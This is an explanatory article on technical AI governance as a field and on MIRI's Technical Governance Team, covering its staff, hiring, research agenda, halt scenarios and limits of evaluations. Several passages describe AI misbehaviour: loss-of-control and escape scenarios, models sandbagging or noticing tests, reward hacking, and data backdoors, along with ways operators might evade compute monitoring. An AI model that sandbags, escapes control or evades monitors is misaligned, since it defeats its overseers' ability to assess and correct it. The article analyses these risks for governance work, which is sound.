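# Technical AI governance as a field of research, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team

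## What technical governance is and how MIRI built a team for it

AI governance consists of the norms, regulations, laws and international agreements through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Technical AI governance, or "technical governance", is technical analysis and tools that support this effort. Examples include estimating how much computing power a company has used and designing a device that lets an inspector confirm the figure. A group of academics led by Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall defined the term in similar words in 2024. In February of that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on extinction risk from AI, founded a technical governance research team.

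Technical governance lies between alignment research and general policy work, which are both older. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An alignment researcher might ask how to train a model to stay honest when nobody is checking its answers. General policy work deals with rules and institutions. A policy researcher might ask whether a government should license the companies that train such models, and which agency should be able to refuse a licence. A technical governance researcher might ask how that agency could detect an unlicensed company training a model in a data centre no official has visited. Answering this takes knowledge of chips and networks, but the answer doesn't make any model safer by itself and is useful only if someone wants to enforce a rule.

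Many of the questions depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. This measure suits legislators because a developer can calculate it before training the model. The European Union's AI Act, as MIRI (2024) noted in its May newsletter, places evaluation and reporting requirements on general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A single chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach that threshold, while ten thousand such chips working together would take under twelve days. A run of this size therefore requires one developer to have a great deal of specialised hardware, which an inspector might be able to find.

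Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though. To learn what a model can do or tends to do, someone has to run a test called an evaluation, such as a set of hacking tasks or a scenario in which the model could gain by cheating. Evaluations come after training, so a regulator may well also want compute thresholds, which come before it.

### Baker's case for technical work

The argument that AI governance needs technical work is older than MIRI's team. Mauricio Baker wrote *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) for people who thought they had to choose between technical work on alignment and non-technical work on governance. He described a third option, work that is technical or draws heavily on technical expertise and that affects the course of AI mainly by improving the chances that governance interventions succeed. He contrasted this with making progress on technical safety problems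 and with building up the communities concerned with them. In a footnote, he also included producing knowledge that helps decision-makers find better interventions.

The second part of the definition, which concerns purpose, mostly determines what counts as technical governance. An evaluation is safety research if a developer runs it to find a flaw to train away, but the same evaluation of the same model is technical governance if a regulator runs it to decide whether the company may release the model. The boundary between the two fields is therefore not sharp, and a researcher can move between them using the same tools.

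Baker put most weight on enforcement. He argued that safe development may need coordination between countries or regulation within them, and that neither works unless someone can catch violators and stop or penalise them. Governments would accept only enforcement methods that are affordable and do not expose commercial or military secrets. Such methods did not yet exist for AI, so engineers had to build them. He gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as an analogy, because its inspectors rely on a wide range of equipment to check that states comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

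His examples, which he called speculative, run from the chip to the satellite:

- Devices on network switches could identify unusually large training runs, and counters on the chips could track how many computations a data centre performs.
- A dead man's switch, a mechanism that disables hardware unless someone keeps renewing permission, could interrupt a rogue developer early in a run.
- Machine learning applied to satellite images could help to find secret data centres, as could instruments that pick up heat and electromagnetic signals.

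The devices would have to be effective, secure, cheap and protective of privacy. They would also have to resist tampering, although Baker thought it might be enough to make large-scale tampering prohibitively expensive.

The rest of Baker's list has less to do with machinery. Information security protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and lets a regulator check a company's data without leaking it. Forecasters estimate which capabilities will arrive and when, and help set the parameters of rules. One of Baker's sample questions was how many FLOP a regulator should treat as highly risky. AI safety experts can turn good practice into technical standards that laws then refer to. People with technical knowledge can also manage or fund such projects, or advise policymakers on which of them are feasible. Baker later added four categories he had missed or underplayed,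 including model evaluations and AI control (overseeing and constraining systems that may not be trustworthy).

Baker passed on one involved expert's estimate that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people did this work in 2022 with a focus on especially large-scale risks. The figure is an insider's guess, but it shows roughly how few people had this focus, and they had no established career path. Baker noted that far more people did similar work with other concerns in mind.

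Two readers replied with cautions. One agreed that monitoring technology had often made arms control possible, but said that during the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty negotiations, engineers had pursued a better monitoring system than the parties politically required, and opponents of the treaty could then present anything less as inadequate. The other, a software engineer who had moved into policy, objected that Baker's essay described tools without addressing who would use them. Both cautions apply to any team that designs checks for an agreement no government has yet asked for, as MIRI's soon would.

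### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI worked on alignment before it worked on governance. It began in 2000 with the aim of bringing about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem. From 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of agents, and from 2017 on a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

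In MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, put policy and communication ahead of research and named an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI as the policy goal. He explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments, though Harlan Stewart called this hope relative when he summarized the change in its April 2024 newsletter.

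The evidence for that hope was mostly public and political attention. An article by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. According to Stewart, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum in December 2023 by asking those present for their probability of an AI doomsday. This attention didn't show that any government was willing to sign a treaty. Bourgon thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to.

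In the update, MIRI said that if governments were not ready for a moratorium, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch" (now capitalized as the Off Switch), the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the field if they later decided to. The update also included a dissent from someone inside the institute, who held that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage and that the institute should direct it at technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards and how to regulate with metrics. The team MIRI later built looks much like that proposal, though it serves the majority's goal.

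### The team

Lisa Thiergart, who had joined MIRI as research manager in summer 2023, founded the Technical Governance Team in February 2024. By April it had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart said the target was five to eight by the end of the year. He said the team would study the limits of existing proposals such as Responsible Scaling Policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable. It would also look for amendments and alternatives, respond to public bodies' requests for comment, and advise policymakers. MIRI advertised for a researcher and a technical writer, and in May it announced that Daniel Filan would soon join part-time to do the writing.

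MIRI set out four aims on the team's first web page, *Technical Governance Team*:

1. Coordination: to strengthen international coordination so that agreements can work and races between developers slow down.
2. Security: to establish strong security standards for frontier AI development.
3. Development safeguards: to make sure that dangerous AI development could be shut down if there were broad international agreement on the need.
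4. Regulation: to improve domestic and international rules, and to identify when current safety plans are likely to fail.

"Development safeguards" is another name for the off switch. Security and regulation would be useful even to a government with no interest in a halt. MIRI's later descriptions of the work are narrower.

Thiergart has since left MIRI. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she spent two years there before going to the Institute for Security and Technology to lead a task force on Security Level 5, a security standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that she once attended, now lists her as chief executive of a company also called Security Level 5, which is prototyping data centres to that standard. Her work still falls within Baker's definition of the field, which included information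 security from the start.

In May 2026 MIRI's *Team* page listed four technical governance researchers: David Abecassis, Peter Barnett, Naci Cankaya and Aaron Scher. Robi Rahman, listed there as a data scientist, is also on the team according to SPAR, a mentoring programme for newcomers to AI safety. That makes five people, the low end of the range MIRI had hoped in December 2024 to reach.

Barnett and Scher both did alignment research before working on governance. According to MIRI's team biographies, Barnett has a master's degree in physics and came to MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment. Scher studied psychology and did independent alignment research before joining in July 2024. He works mainly on verification, which means checking that a developer or state is keeping to a rule or agreement. Abecassis was lead designer of the strategy game *Teamfight Tactics* before he studied competition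 between the United States and China.

### How MIRI describes the work to applicants

MIRI moved from alignment to governance but has mostly not explained where one stops and the other starts. It comes closest to a definition on the team's first web page, with the phrase "technical research in service of governance goals". This is similar to Baker's definition but doesn't name anything that it excludes. Barnett's profile on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes his job only as "Technical AI Governance research at MIRI". In December 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team listed the Technical Governance Team in the institute's research portfolio alongside "some alignment research (though much less than before)". So MIRI treats the two as separate lines of research, but the reasons for separating them are Baker's, not MIRI's.

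MIRI's job advertisements give a better idea of the difference in practice. Its advertisement for a researcher, *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025), is dated September 2025 on one job board, and job boards still listed the position in June 2026. MIRI tells applicants that they would spend most of the day on reading, writing and meetings. A researcher might work out how AI systems could cause large-scale harm, answer a US agency's request for comment, or borrow risk management practices from other industries. They might also build an evaluation that exposes a weakness in current policy, brief policymakers, or write a report on the limits of a company's safety document. The job pays $120,000 to $200,000 a year.

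MIRI does not require applicants to have a degree. It looks for a strong background in AI safety, together with experience in compute governance, in policy, or as a generalist who has done good safety research. Research or engineering experience with frontier models is a "bonus". Baker, by contrast, describes hardware engineers, machine learning engineers and specialists in electromagnetism building enforcement tools. MIRI's researchers mostly analyse and specify such tools, and a team of five could hardly do more. Their work is therefore technical more because of the knowledge it draws on than because of what they build.

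Applicants must also broadly share MIRI's values and be willing to work toward its goals, which it states in the advertisement: "the world needs to build an Off Switch for AI". Advocacy groups commonly hire this way, but research groups do so less often. The requirement does not necessarily bias the team's findings. An engineer's opinion of a halt does not change whether a sensor can tell training from other heavy computation, and MIRI also asks for people who will point out flaws in their own and others' thinking. But the requirement does affect which questions the team takes up, so it will probably do more work on making a halt feasible than on whether a halt is wise.

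Two further job advertisements from 2026 suggest that the team may be moving from criticising other people's rules to designing an agreement of its own. The advertisement for a *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*, at $120,000 to $230,000, lists designing plans for international coordination first among the team's tasks and commenting to public bodies last, nearly the reverse of the order in the researcher advertisement. The item on the limitations of current safety proposals, which was prominent in 2024, no longer appears. The order of a list is weak evidence, however.

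In August 2026 MIRI advertised a job on the Technical Governance Team for someone to carry the research into policy, preferably in Washington, with a salary of $100,000 to $300,000. The hire would brief government offices, comment on draft legislation, and take a policy "from broad idea to draft legislation". MIRI values a background in government more than one in AI safety for this job, although candidates should know its worldview from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The advertisement doesn't include the phrase about the Off Switch, but MIRI still requires candidates to share its goals. Drafting bills is policy work by most definitions, so the team's staffing does not follow any theoretical division between technical governance and policy.

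### The fellowship and the way in

MIRI also tried to train its own recruits. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, by William Brewer and Peter Barnett (2025), offered eight weeks of full-time research at $1,200 a week. One of the main purposes was to find permanent staff. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley choosing a project, then work on it remotely for seven weeks with the team's guidance. Barnett told a prospective applicant that the cohort might have anywhere from 5 to 20 fellows, depending on who applied. Even 5 would have matched the size of the team supervising them.

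The eight sample projects are perhaps the best short guide to what MIRI means by technical governance. Half of them concern hardware. One is about which signals from a monitored chip reveal that it is training a model when the operator is trying to hide this. Another is about whether today's chips are really too insecure for remote checks, as people commonly assume, or whether additions such as video surveillance could make them good enough. The other projects cover law, history and politics: the US president's legal power to halt AI development, the confidence-building measures that helped earlier arms control treaties, the place of companies and other non-state actors in an agreement, and the incidents that might shift opinion towards stronger rules. Brewer and Barnett wanted people who could work alone for long stretches on topics that mix technical and political considerations, and the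 projects reflect that mix. Nearly all of them would support an international halt.

The fellowship ran in summer 2026. In September MIRI published the material it had prepared for the fellows as a guide for newcomers, with a reading list on how to do research, another on earlier work in the field, and tips from the team. It suggested that newcomers spend their first couple of dozen hours after an introductory AI safety course on the guide, and observed that promising researchers had usually spent considerable time learning the subject before they applied to any programme. MIRI shared the material partly because it does not plan another fellowship in the near future. Newcomers may still write to the team directly, but for now the usual way to join is to apply for a job.

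## Choosing a question: the academic catalogue and MIRI's agenda

Newcomers to technical governance can choose a research question from two long lists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 101 example questions for technical researchers and their funders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out about 400 questions for MIRI's team. Barnett and Scher name the 2024 catalogue as one of the two earlier works most like their own. The lists overlap a good deal, but the catalogue covers many policy aims without ranking them, while Barnett and Scher chose their most important questions with human extinction in mind.

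### The catalogue and its grid

The catalogue has 33 authors, including Mauricio Baker, who had argued for this kind of work in 2022. Only Reuel and Bucknall endorse everything in it. A revised version came out in 2025 after peer review.

The academic catalogue uses "technical" to refer to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related subjects. Technical work can help governance in three ways. It can identify a need for a rule, as when researchers who follow progress in video generation warn that convincing deepfakes are close. It can inform a choice between rules, such as making developers register their models or disclose information, because technical details may decide which works better. And it can enhance the options by providing a way to enforce them. If auditors had reliable ways to test a model without seeing inside it, regulators could demand more outside audits.

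Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. The columns are four "targets", the parts of an AI system that someone might want to govern. Data means the datasets developers use to train and test a system. Compute includes chips and other hardware. Models and algorithms are the software, including its design and the numbers it learns in training. Deployment is the use of the finished system in the world and the effects of that use. The rows are six "capacities", the things a governing body or its helpers need to be able to do.

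Assessment is the ability to find out what a system does and how it affects society. One open problem is knowing when a model has been tested enough. If a model never shows a dangerous skill, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out, so such tests set only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. Verification is narrower because it checks a specific claim, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset, whereas assessment would involve finding out what data was used. Researchers have proposed a protocol for checking such a statement, but the developer has to hand over its data, model weights and code, and the protocol can miss a small amount of harmful data. That may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off.

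Access is the ability to interact with a system, including its internals, and to get relevant data without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Outside auditors often have only "black-box" access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. With "white-box" access they could also inspect the weights. Researchers don't yet know which audits need which level of access between these extremes, or how much each level adds to the risk of theft or misuse. Security is the protection of a system's components from unauthorized access, use or tampering. When anyone can download a model, a little further training can turn it to malicious purposes. An open problem is how to build models that resist this but that people can still adapt for legitimate purposes.

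The other two capacities apply to all four targets. Operationalization turns principles, laws and policy goals into procedures and technical standards. For example, regulators often use training compute as their measure of risk, but small models can outperform larger ones, and it is unclear whether the compute a developer spends preparing data should count. Ecosystem monitoring means studying how AI development and its effects change over time. One open problem is how to collect the information that public databases of AI incidents lack. These databases rely on news reports, which leave out incidents that companies kept to themselves and often the technical details that would explain the cause.

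Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, more robust or more capable, except where it supports governance. Like Baker, they distinguish the field from alignment research by its purpose, and they admit that security is a borderline case. They also exclude governments' own use of AI and the use of AI to defend against harm from AI. They leave out a column for companies' internal processes because the difficulties there are mostly not technical.

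"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" does not judge which policies are desirable. Some of the aims behind its questions conflict, since wide access to a model can make it harder to secure, and its authors do not expect any one government to use all the answers. They warn against relying on technical fixes for what are often disputes about values, and they warn that some of the tools could do harm. For example, hardware that reveals secret training runs to a regulator could help a government spy on people who use the same hardware legitimately.

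The grid came more from discussion among experts than from a survey of an existing field. Reuel and colleagues first searched two academic databases for titles and abstracts that combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation, and found nothing. They then searched the wider literature on AI governance, drafted a set of categories and revised it with more than 30 researchers and practitioners, themselves included. The empty search suggests that hardly anyone used the label, but the catalogue's long bibliography shows that people were already doing the work. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to test their categories against.

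### Rules without tools

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a companion to the catalogue, argues for doing the work that the catalogue lists. It compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with what the technical tools of the time could do. It calls for more machine learning research on the tools that regulatory proposals take for granted, and for closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers, with more technical expertise inside government.

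Reuel and colleagues are most persuasive when they give examples. The EU's AI Act asks for attention to bias in the data behind high-risk systems, but researchers have no agreed technical definition of fairness. The Act also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them using standard protocols, but no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. In the United States, a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report the training of certain powerful models. Companies could easily comply, but it was hard to catch one that didn't report because, as Reuel and colleagues put it, "there's no method to verify if a large model is being trained".

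They also worried that badly designed registration schemes or pre-release approvals might burden researchers and favour large companies over small ones without making products safe. This argument for technical work doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence, and it holds for a regulator who mainly cares about privacy or discrimination.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher begin with four outcomes they want to avoid. One is loss of control, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals disempower humanity and probably cause its extinction. The others are misuse, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with AI's help; war between great powers over AI; and "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something like a permanent global dictatorship. They consider loss of control the default result if anyone soon builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that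 far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

They then describe four ways in which states might respond to advanced AI, and sort most of their questions by scenario.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the Off Switch that MIRI wants and at some point use it to stop frontier development. Barnett and Scher divide the Halt into stages. Governments may first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer. A pause of months or years follows, and then a moratorium that could last decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can proceed safely.

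In the "US National Project", the American government takes control of domestic AI development and races to build ASI before its rivals. The government hopes to gain a decisive advantage and use it to suppress competing projects. Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure, including China overtaking the United States, a war that starts before the project finishes, and an ASI that does not do what its makers intended.

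"Light-Touch" resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little government intervention. Barnett and Scher expect companies to race each other, foreign states to steal their models, and some developers to release dangerous ones openly. They doubt it can last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to national security.

In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers hold each other back by threatening to damage any AI project that gets too far ahead. This requires projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival states to see what is happening and interfere.

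The ratings below are Barnett and Scher's own.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The Halt has the lowest or joint-lowest rating in every column. This is partly because Barnett and Scher derived the ratings mainly from their descriptions of the scenarios, and the description of the Halt already has countries cooperating. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but this doesn't raise any of the risk ratings. A government choosing a strategy would also want to know how likely an attempt at a Halt is to fail, and where the world would stand afterwards.

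Their case for the Halt depends more on their view of alignment than on the table. They think researchers do not know how to control the goals of advanced AI and may need decades to learn, so any plan to build ASI soon is reckless. They accept that most governments disagree, so for now they ask only for the Off Switch, as MIRI's 2024 strategy update did. They argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should want it too, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. To guard against authoritarian abuse of such a system, they propose a treaty that binds all countries equally and that countries enforce together, but they still rate the risk of lock-in as moderate.

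They put a star beside the questions they consider especially important, and three of these show the range:

- What is the detailed design of the Off Switch? Plans for it have no concrete goal yet, so Barnett and Scher want someone to describe levels of restriction for different amounts of political will, and a minimal version that might work in the United States alone.
- How much compute would governments need to monitor after a halt? As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so a limit that is adequate at first may later miss dangerous projects.
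- What could governments control besides compute and security? One idea is to steer expert researchers into safer work, as the United States did when it gave former Soviet weapons scientists incentives to stay away from nuclear technology.

### One question in both documents

Suppose a government wants to know whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. Question 17 in the catalogue, under assessment of compute, is the similar question of whether computing work can be reliably classified as training a model, running one, or something unrelated to AI. Reuel and colleagues describe two difficulties. Customers want privacy, so the method should use only the kind of general data that cloud companies already collect. And a customer with something to hide might add noise to its use of the chips, or split the job among several accounts, companies or sites.

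If the operator declares that it only runs existing models, the government has a claim to check, and the question becomes one of verification. The tools change too, because an operator that wants to prove its honesty can cooperate, for instance by using hardware that attests to the code it ran. If the government suspects that someone has interfered with that hardware, it also has a security problem. The grid therefore helps break a practical question into parts for different specialists. In a reading guide, the authors recommend question 17's topic to hardware engineers, cryptographers and machine learning theorists. They do not indicate whether it matters more than, say, measuring the water that data centres use.

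The question matters a great deal in MIRI's agenda. It comes under a starred heading on how governments can monitor the compute they know about, because a Halt would depend on such monitoring. Barnett and Scher ask which differences between kinds of computing work are hard to fake, and what the least intrusive adequate check would be. They raise much the same question under the US National Project, where the purpose is to measure America's lead over China. There they ask whether an outsider could detect a training run by watching the local power grid, and they mark the question as best suited to people inside government. The same technique could therefore be used for spying as well as for inspections that both sides have agreed to.

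The scenario also affects what would count as an answer. If the law only requires companies to report large training runs, it may be enough to establish that a data centre is running an existing model. Barnett and Scher think that during a Halt governments may also have to restrict the further training of finished models, or even the running of some of them, so an inspector could need to know which model the data centre is running and what for.

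The two lists therefore suit different readers. An engineer with no opinion about extinction can find a problem in the catalogue that suits her skills, and probably a regulator who would like it solved, but not advice on what is urgent. MIRI's agenda does include that advice, which is useful to anyone who shares MIRI's view of the risks. It also covers non-technical questions that the catalogue excludes, such as which diplomatic back-channels could calm a dispute over a suspected violation. Its ranking is coarse, though, because the starred questions and their sub-questions make up about 40% of the projects, or roughly 160.

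That ranking depends on beliefs that Barnett and Scher list in an appendix, including that a long international halt is politically and technically feasible, that alignment is hard, and that defensive technology will often fail to keep up with offensive uses of AI. Someone who rejected these beliefs would have little reason to put the design of an Off Switch first. They might still want to know what a data centre is doing, since that question also arises under export controls and reporting rules.

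### Research with a fixed goal

MIRI settled on its policy goal before the team wrote its agenda, and it hires people who are willing to work toward that goal. An outsider could reasonably suspect that such a team will favour answers that support the goal. Even without falsifying anything, a researcher who wants a halt to be possible may search longer for a way to monitor chips than for a way to evade the monitoring, or may accept weaker proof when the result is welcome. Parts of the agenda give grounds for this suspicion. For example, one of its questions is how to convince decision makers that an Off Switch is a good idea, which is more a task for a campaign than a subject for research.

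In the team's defence, it states the goal on the first page of the agenda, so readers can allow for it. Other people, including engineers who think a halt is foolish, can also check technical findings by repeating measurements on their own machines. Barnett and Scher also ask questions whose answers could weaken their case, such as how viable compute governance is and how far AI capabilities would have to spread before an Off Switch became infeasible. They expect that some objections from decision makers will be legitimate and may require changing the plan.

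This defence seems right for measurements but weaker for judgements. Nobody can rerun the risk ratings in the table above, or test whether a treaty is politically feasible, and the agenda's research priorities depend on such judgements. Being open about goals doesn't solve that problem, although it makes it easier to see. The academics have interests too. They are mostly technical researchers and, as one would expect, they recommend more funding for technical research on AI governance in a policy brief attached to the catalogue. They may well be correct.

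### Who else has taken up the label

Oxford has done much to establish technical AI governance as an academic subject. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), the initiative expected to fund seven doctorates a year from the following autumn, and nearly 100 researchers came to its first networking evening for the field. Its director, Robert Trager, and Bucknall, who also has a post there, both co-wrote the catalogue. This is therefore evidence that the field's founders attracted money and an audience, but not yet that others had adopted their idea.

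By 2026 there was better evidence of that. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in AI research, hosted the Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research in Seoul. One workshop paper, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), came from two researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center who were not among the catalogue's authors. They used the catalogue's six capacities as their basic vocabulary but criticized its grid for overlooking foreign policy. The grid is deliberately general, they noted, while mistakes in foreign policy can be catastrophic, and secrecy and disputes over what counts as success make AI systems there unusually hard to evaluate.

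To measure the gap, they screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, published between 2018 and April 2026. Keyword matching produced 1,370 candidates, which they sorted using language models and some manual checks. Only 12 papers evaluated AI for foreign policy. Five dealt with real statecraft, such as the risk that language models escalate a military crisis, and seven used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. That is about 0.015% of the records, but the percentage means little because the collection includes a lot of general machine learning research, which wouldn't be expected to cover diplomacy. The screen also doesn't count how many papers use the label "technical AI governance".

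Using the catalogue's categories, Pozniak and Sania found that the few relevant papers were overwhelmingly about assessment, with little on access, verification, security or operationalization. They also labelled five foreign-policy tasks with the capacities each would need. They placed one of these tasks, monitoring whether states comply with an agreement, under verification and ecosystem monitoring.

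## Testing whether a proposed rule can work: evaluations and comments to agencies

In spring 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked for advice on how federal agencies should buy AI. Its guidance mentioned "adequate testing and safeguards", a phrase that assumes tests can show whether a system is dangerous. MIRI (2024) looked at how developers test their systems and concluded that current methods might not show this. It advised agencies not to buy a powerful system unless the vendor could justify its tests.

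For other rules, the Technical Governance Team has also found the technical assumption behind the rule, examined whether it holds, and then told the agency what to change. Rules that rely on evaluations need what the academic catalogue calls assessment. To examine these rules, the team has mostly argued from other people's published results rather than run its own experiments.

### What a test can show

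*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues, as the catalogue does, that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. A model that fails a test might have succeeded with a better prompt, further training or better tools. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation", and they have no principled way to tell when it is complete.

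Suppose a model passes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with simple prompting and 60% with better tools. Each result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If a rule required extra security for any model that could pass at least half the tasks, an evaluator who stopped after the first result would wrongly conclude that this model didn't need it.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, the model exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities (programming errors that let an attacker overwrite a computer's memory). Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

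Even the lower bound needs care, because a model can sometimes get a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answers. A model that passes this way has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one the evaluator meant to measure. Researchers call this problem reward hacking, and MIRI published a review of research on it in September 2026.

### Misuse and autonomous systems

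To assess misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than any attacker could, even if they don't find its limit. In the invented example, 60% would be good enough if the best attackers could reach only 50%. Evaluators can gain this advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could meet this standard in principle, but that those of 2024 did not. They also doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state, whose abilities are secret.

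If the danger is that a model acts on its own, evaluators need a close estimate of the most it can do, which nobody can observe. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human managed to elicit. It might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. MIRI (2024) pointed to an early sign of such awareness in March 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus appeared to notice that it was being evaluated. Further training can force a model to reveal some abilities, but only where humans have examples to train it on, and they have none for attacks that no human has thought of.

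The developer also needs to know what the model is inclined to do. Researchers can test this with "honeypots", situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. A model that tries to do harm is misaligned, but one that doesn't may be safe or may have detected the test.

### Why forecasts are weaker

Some models may be too dangerous even to train, so developers also use evaluations to predict what their next models will do. They look for precursors, which are milder abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one, and assume these will appear far enough ahead to give a warning.

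Suppose a developer runs its tests each time training compute doubles. If the precursor appears after 1.2 doublings and the dangerous ability after 1.8, the developer will find both at once in the test at two doublings. More frequent tests would reveal the precursor first, unless the two abilities have a common cause and appear together. Better algorithms or elicitation could also lead from the precursor to the dangerous ability without any extra compute.

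A bad forecast matters less for misuse than for misalignment, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. Those steps may come too late for a misaligned model, which could do harm during training or while only the company's staff are using it.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them. Anyone who infers from tests that an existing model is safe makes at least three. Barnett and Thiergart consider each of them easier to justify for misuse than for autonomous systems:

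| Assumption | Misuse by people | Harm by an autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm | May be justifiable, though hard against states | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that humans miss |
| A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task | May be justifiable, with expert knowledge | No clear way to justify it |
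| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | May be justifiable, if evaluators have better access than attackers | No clear way to justify it |

The second assumption is needed because evaluators can't ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they give it a substitute task, such as a programming test. A model's failure on that task is reassuring only if no one could cause the same harm without the skill it tests.

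Forecasts depend on seven assumptions. Three correspond to the ones in the table, applied to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous abilities, that they appear early enough, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that evaluators can use this information to make accurate predictions. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can currently show rigorously that precursors are necessary or that they appear early enough. Tracking what makes models more capable looks more feasible, especially if developers have to report honestly on what goes into their models.

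Outside experts would judge the justifications, and the developer would publish them unless they might help an attacker. Regulators could forbid further development, and some deployments, if tests showed too high a probability of danger or if the developer had not listed and justified its assumptions.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so if the experts agreed, much frontier development would have to stop. A developer could fairly complain that a transparency rule had become a moratorium, which MIRI wants. But a developer that offers test results as proof of safety should be able to explain why they prove it. The proposal leaves open who would choose the experts and what would happen if they disagreed.

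### The case for evaluations

As long as people judge a model by its behaviour, they can't show that they have seen the best it can do. This limit is logical, so newer models and better tests don't remove it. The claimed limits on forecasting and on autonomous systems depend on the state of the science and could change. MIRI's March 2024 comment suggested one way forward, which is that researchers might explain how models perform tasks well enough to show that a particular model lacks the mechanisms needed for a dangerous task.

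*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which is closely related to *Declare and Justify*, proposes a "Validity Case". An assessor would ask whether the measurements support the claim and which assumptions rule out other interpretations. But the evidence required would depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and on what alternatives exist. Regulators wouldn't always have to settle on a single explanation before acting.

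The best argument for evaluations relies on similar flexibility. A regulator has to decide somehow, and a test result is better than a guess. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluations to continue because evaluations can prove that a danger exists, give governments a shared set of facts, and mark the latest point at which someone must act. MIRI (2024) made a similar case for training compute in a comment to the Commerce Department, calling it an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities and risks but the best available, and recommending its use until a better one was found.

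The same reasoning should apply to evaluations, but the harm from a mistake depends on what the measure is for. Little harm is done if a compute threshold makes a company file an unnecessary report, but if a test wrongly clears a model and the developer publishes its weights, nobody can take them back. Evaluations are therefore better suited to triggering precautions than to waiving them.

Barnett and Thiergart admit they have no adequate answer to what should replace evaluations as the main assurance of safety. For now, they recommend cautious "red lines", which are test results that would halt development until the developer made a more principled case for safety. They also want outside auditors to have the same access as the developer's own staff. One option is for the auditors to test first, then the developer, then the auditors again after reviewing the developer's work.

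### What agencies heard and what they did

The team's research page lists eight policy comments, dated from March 2024 to May 2025. Three went to agencies that were drafting documents on AI risk or reporting.

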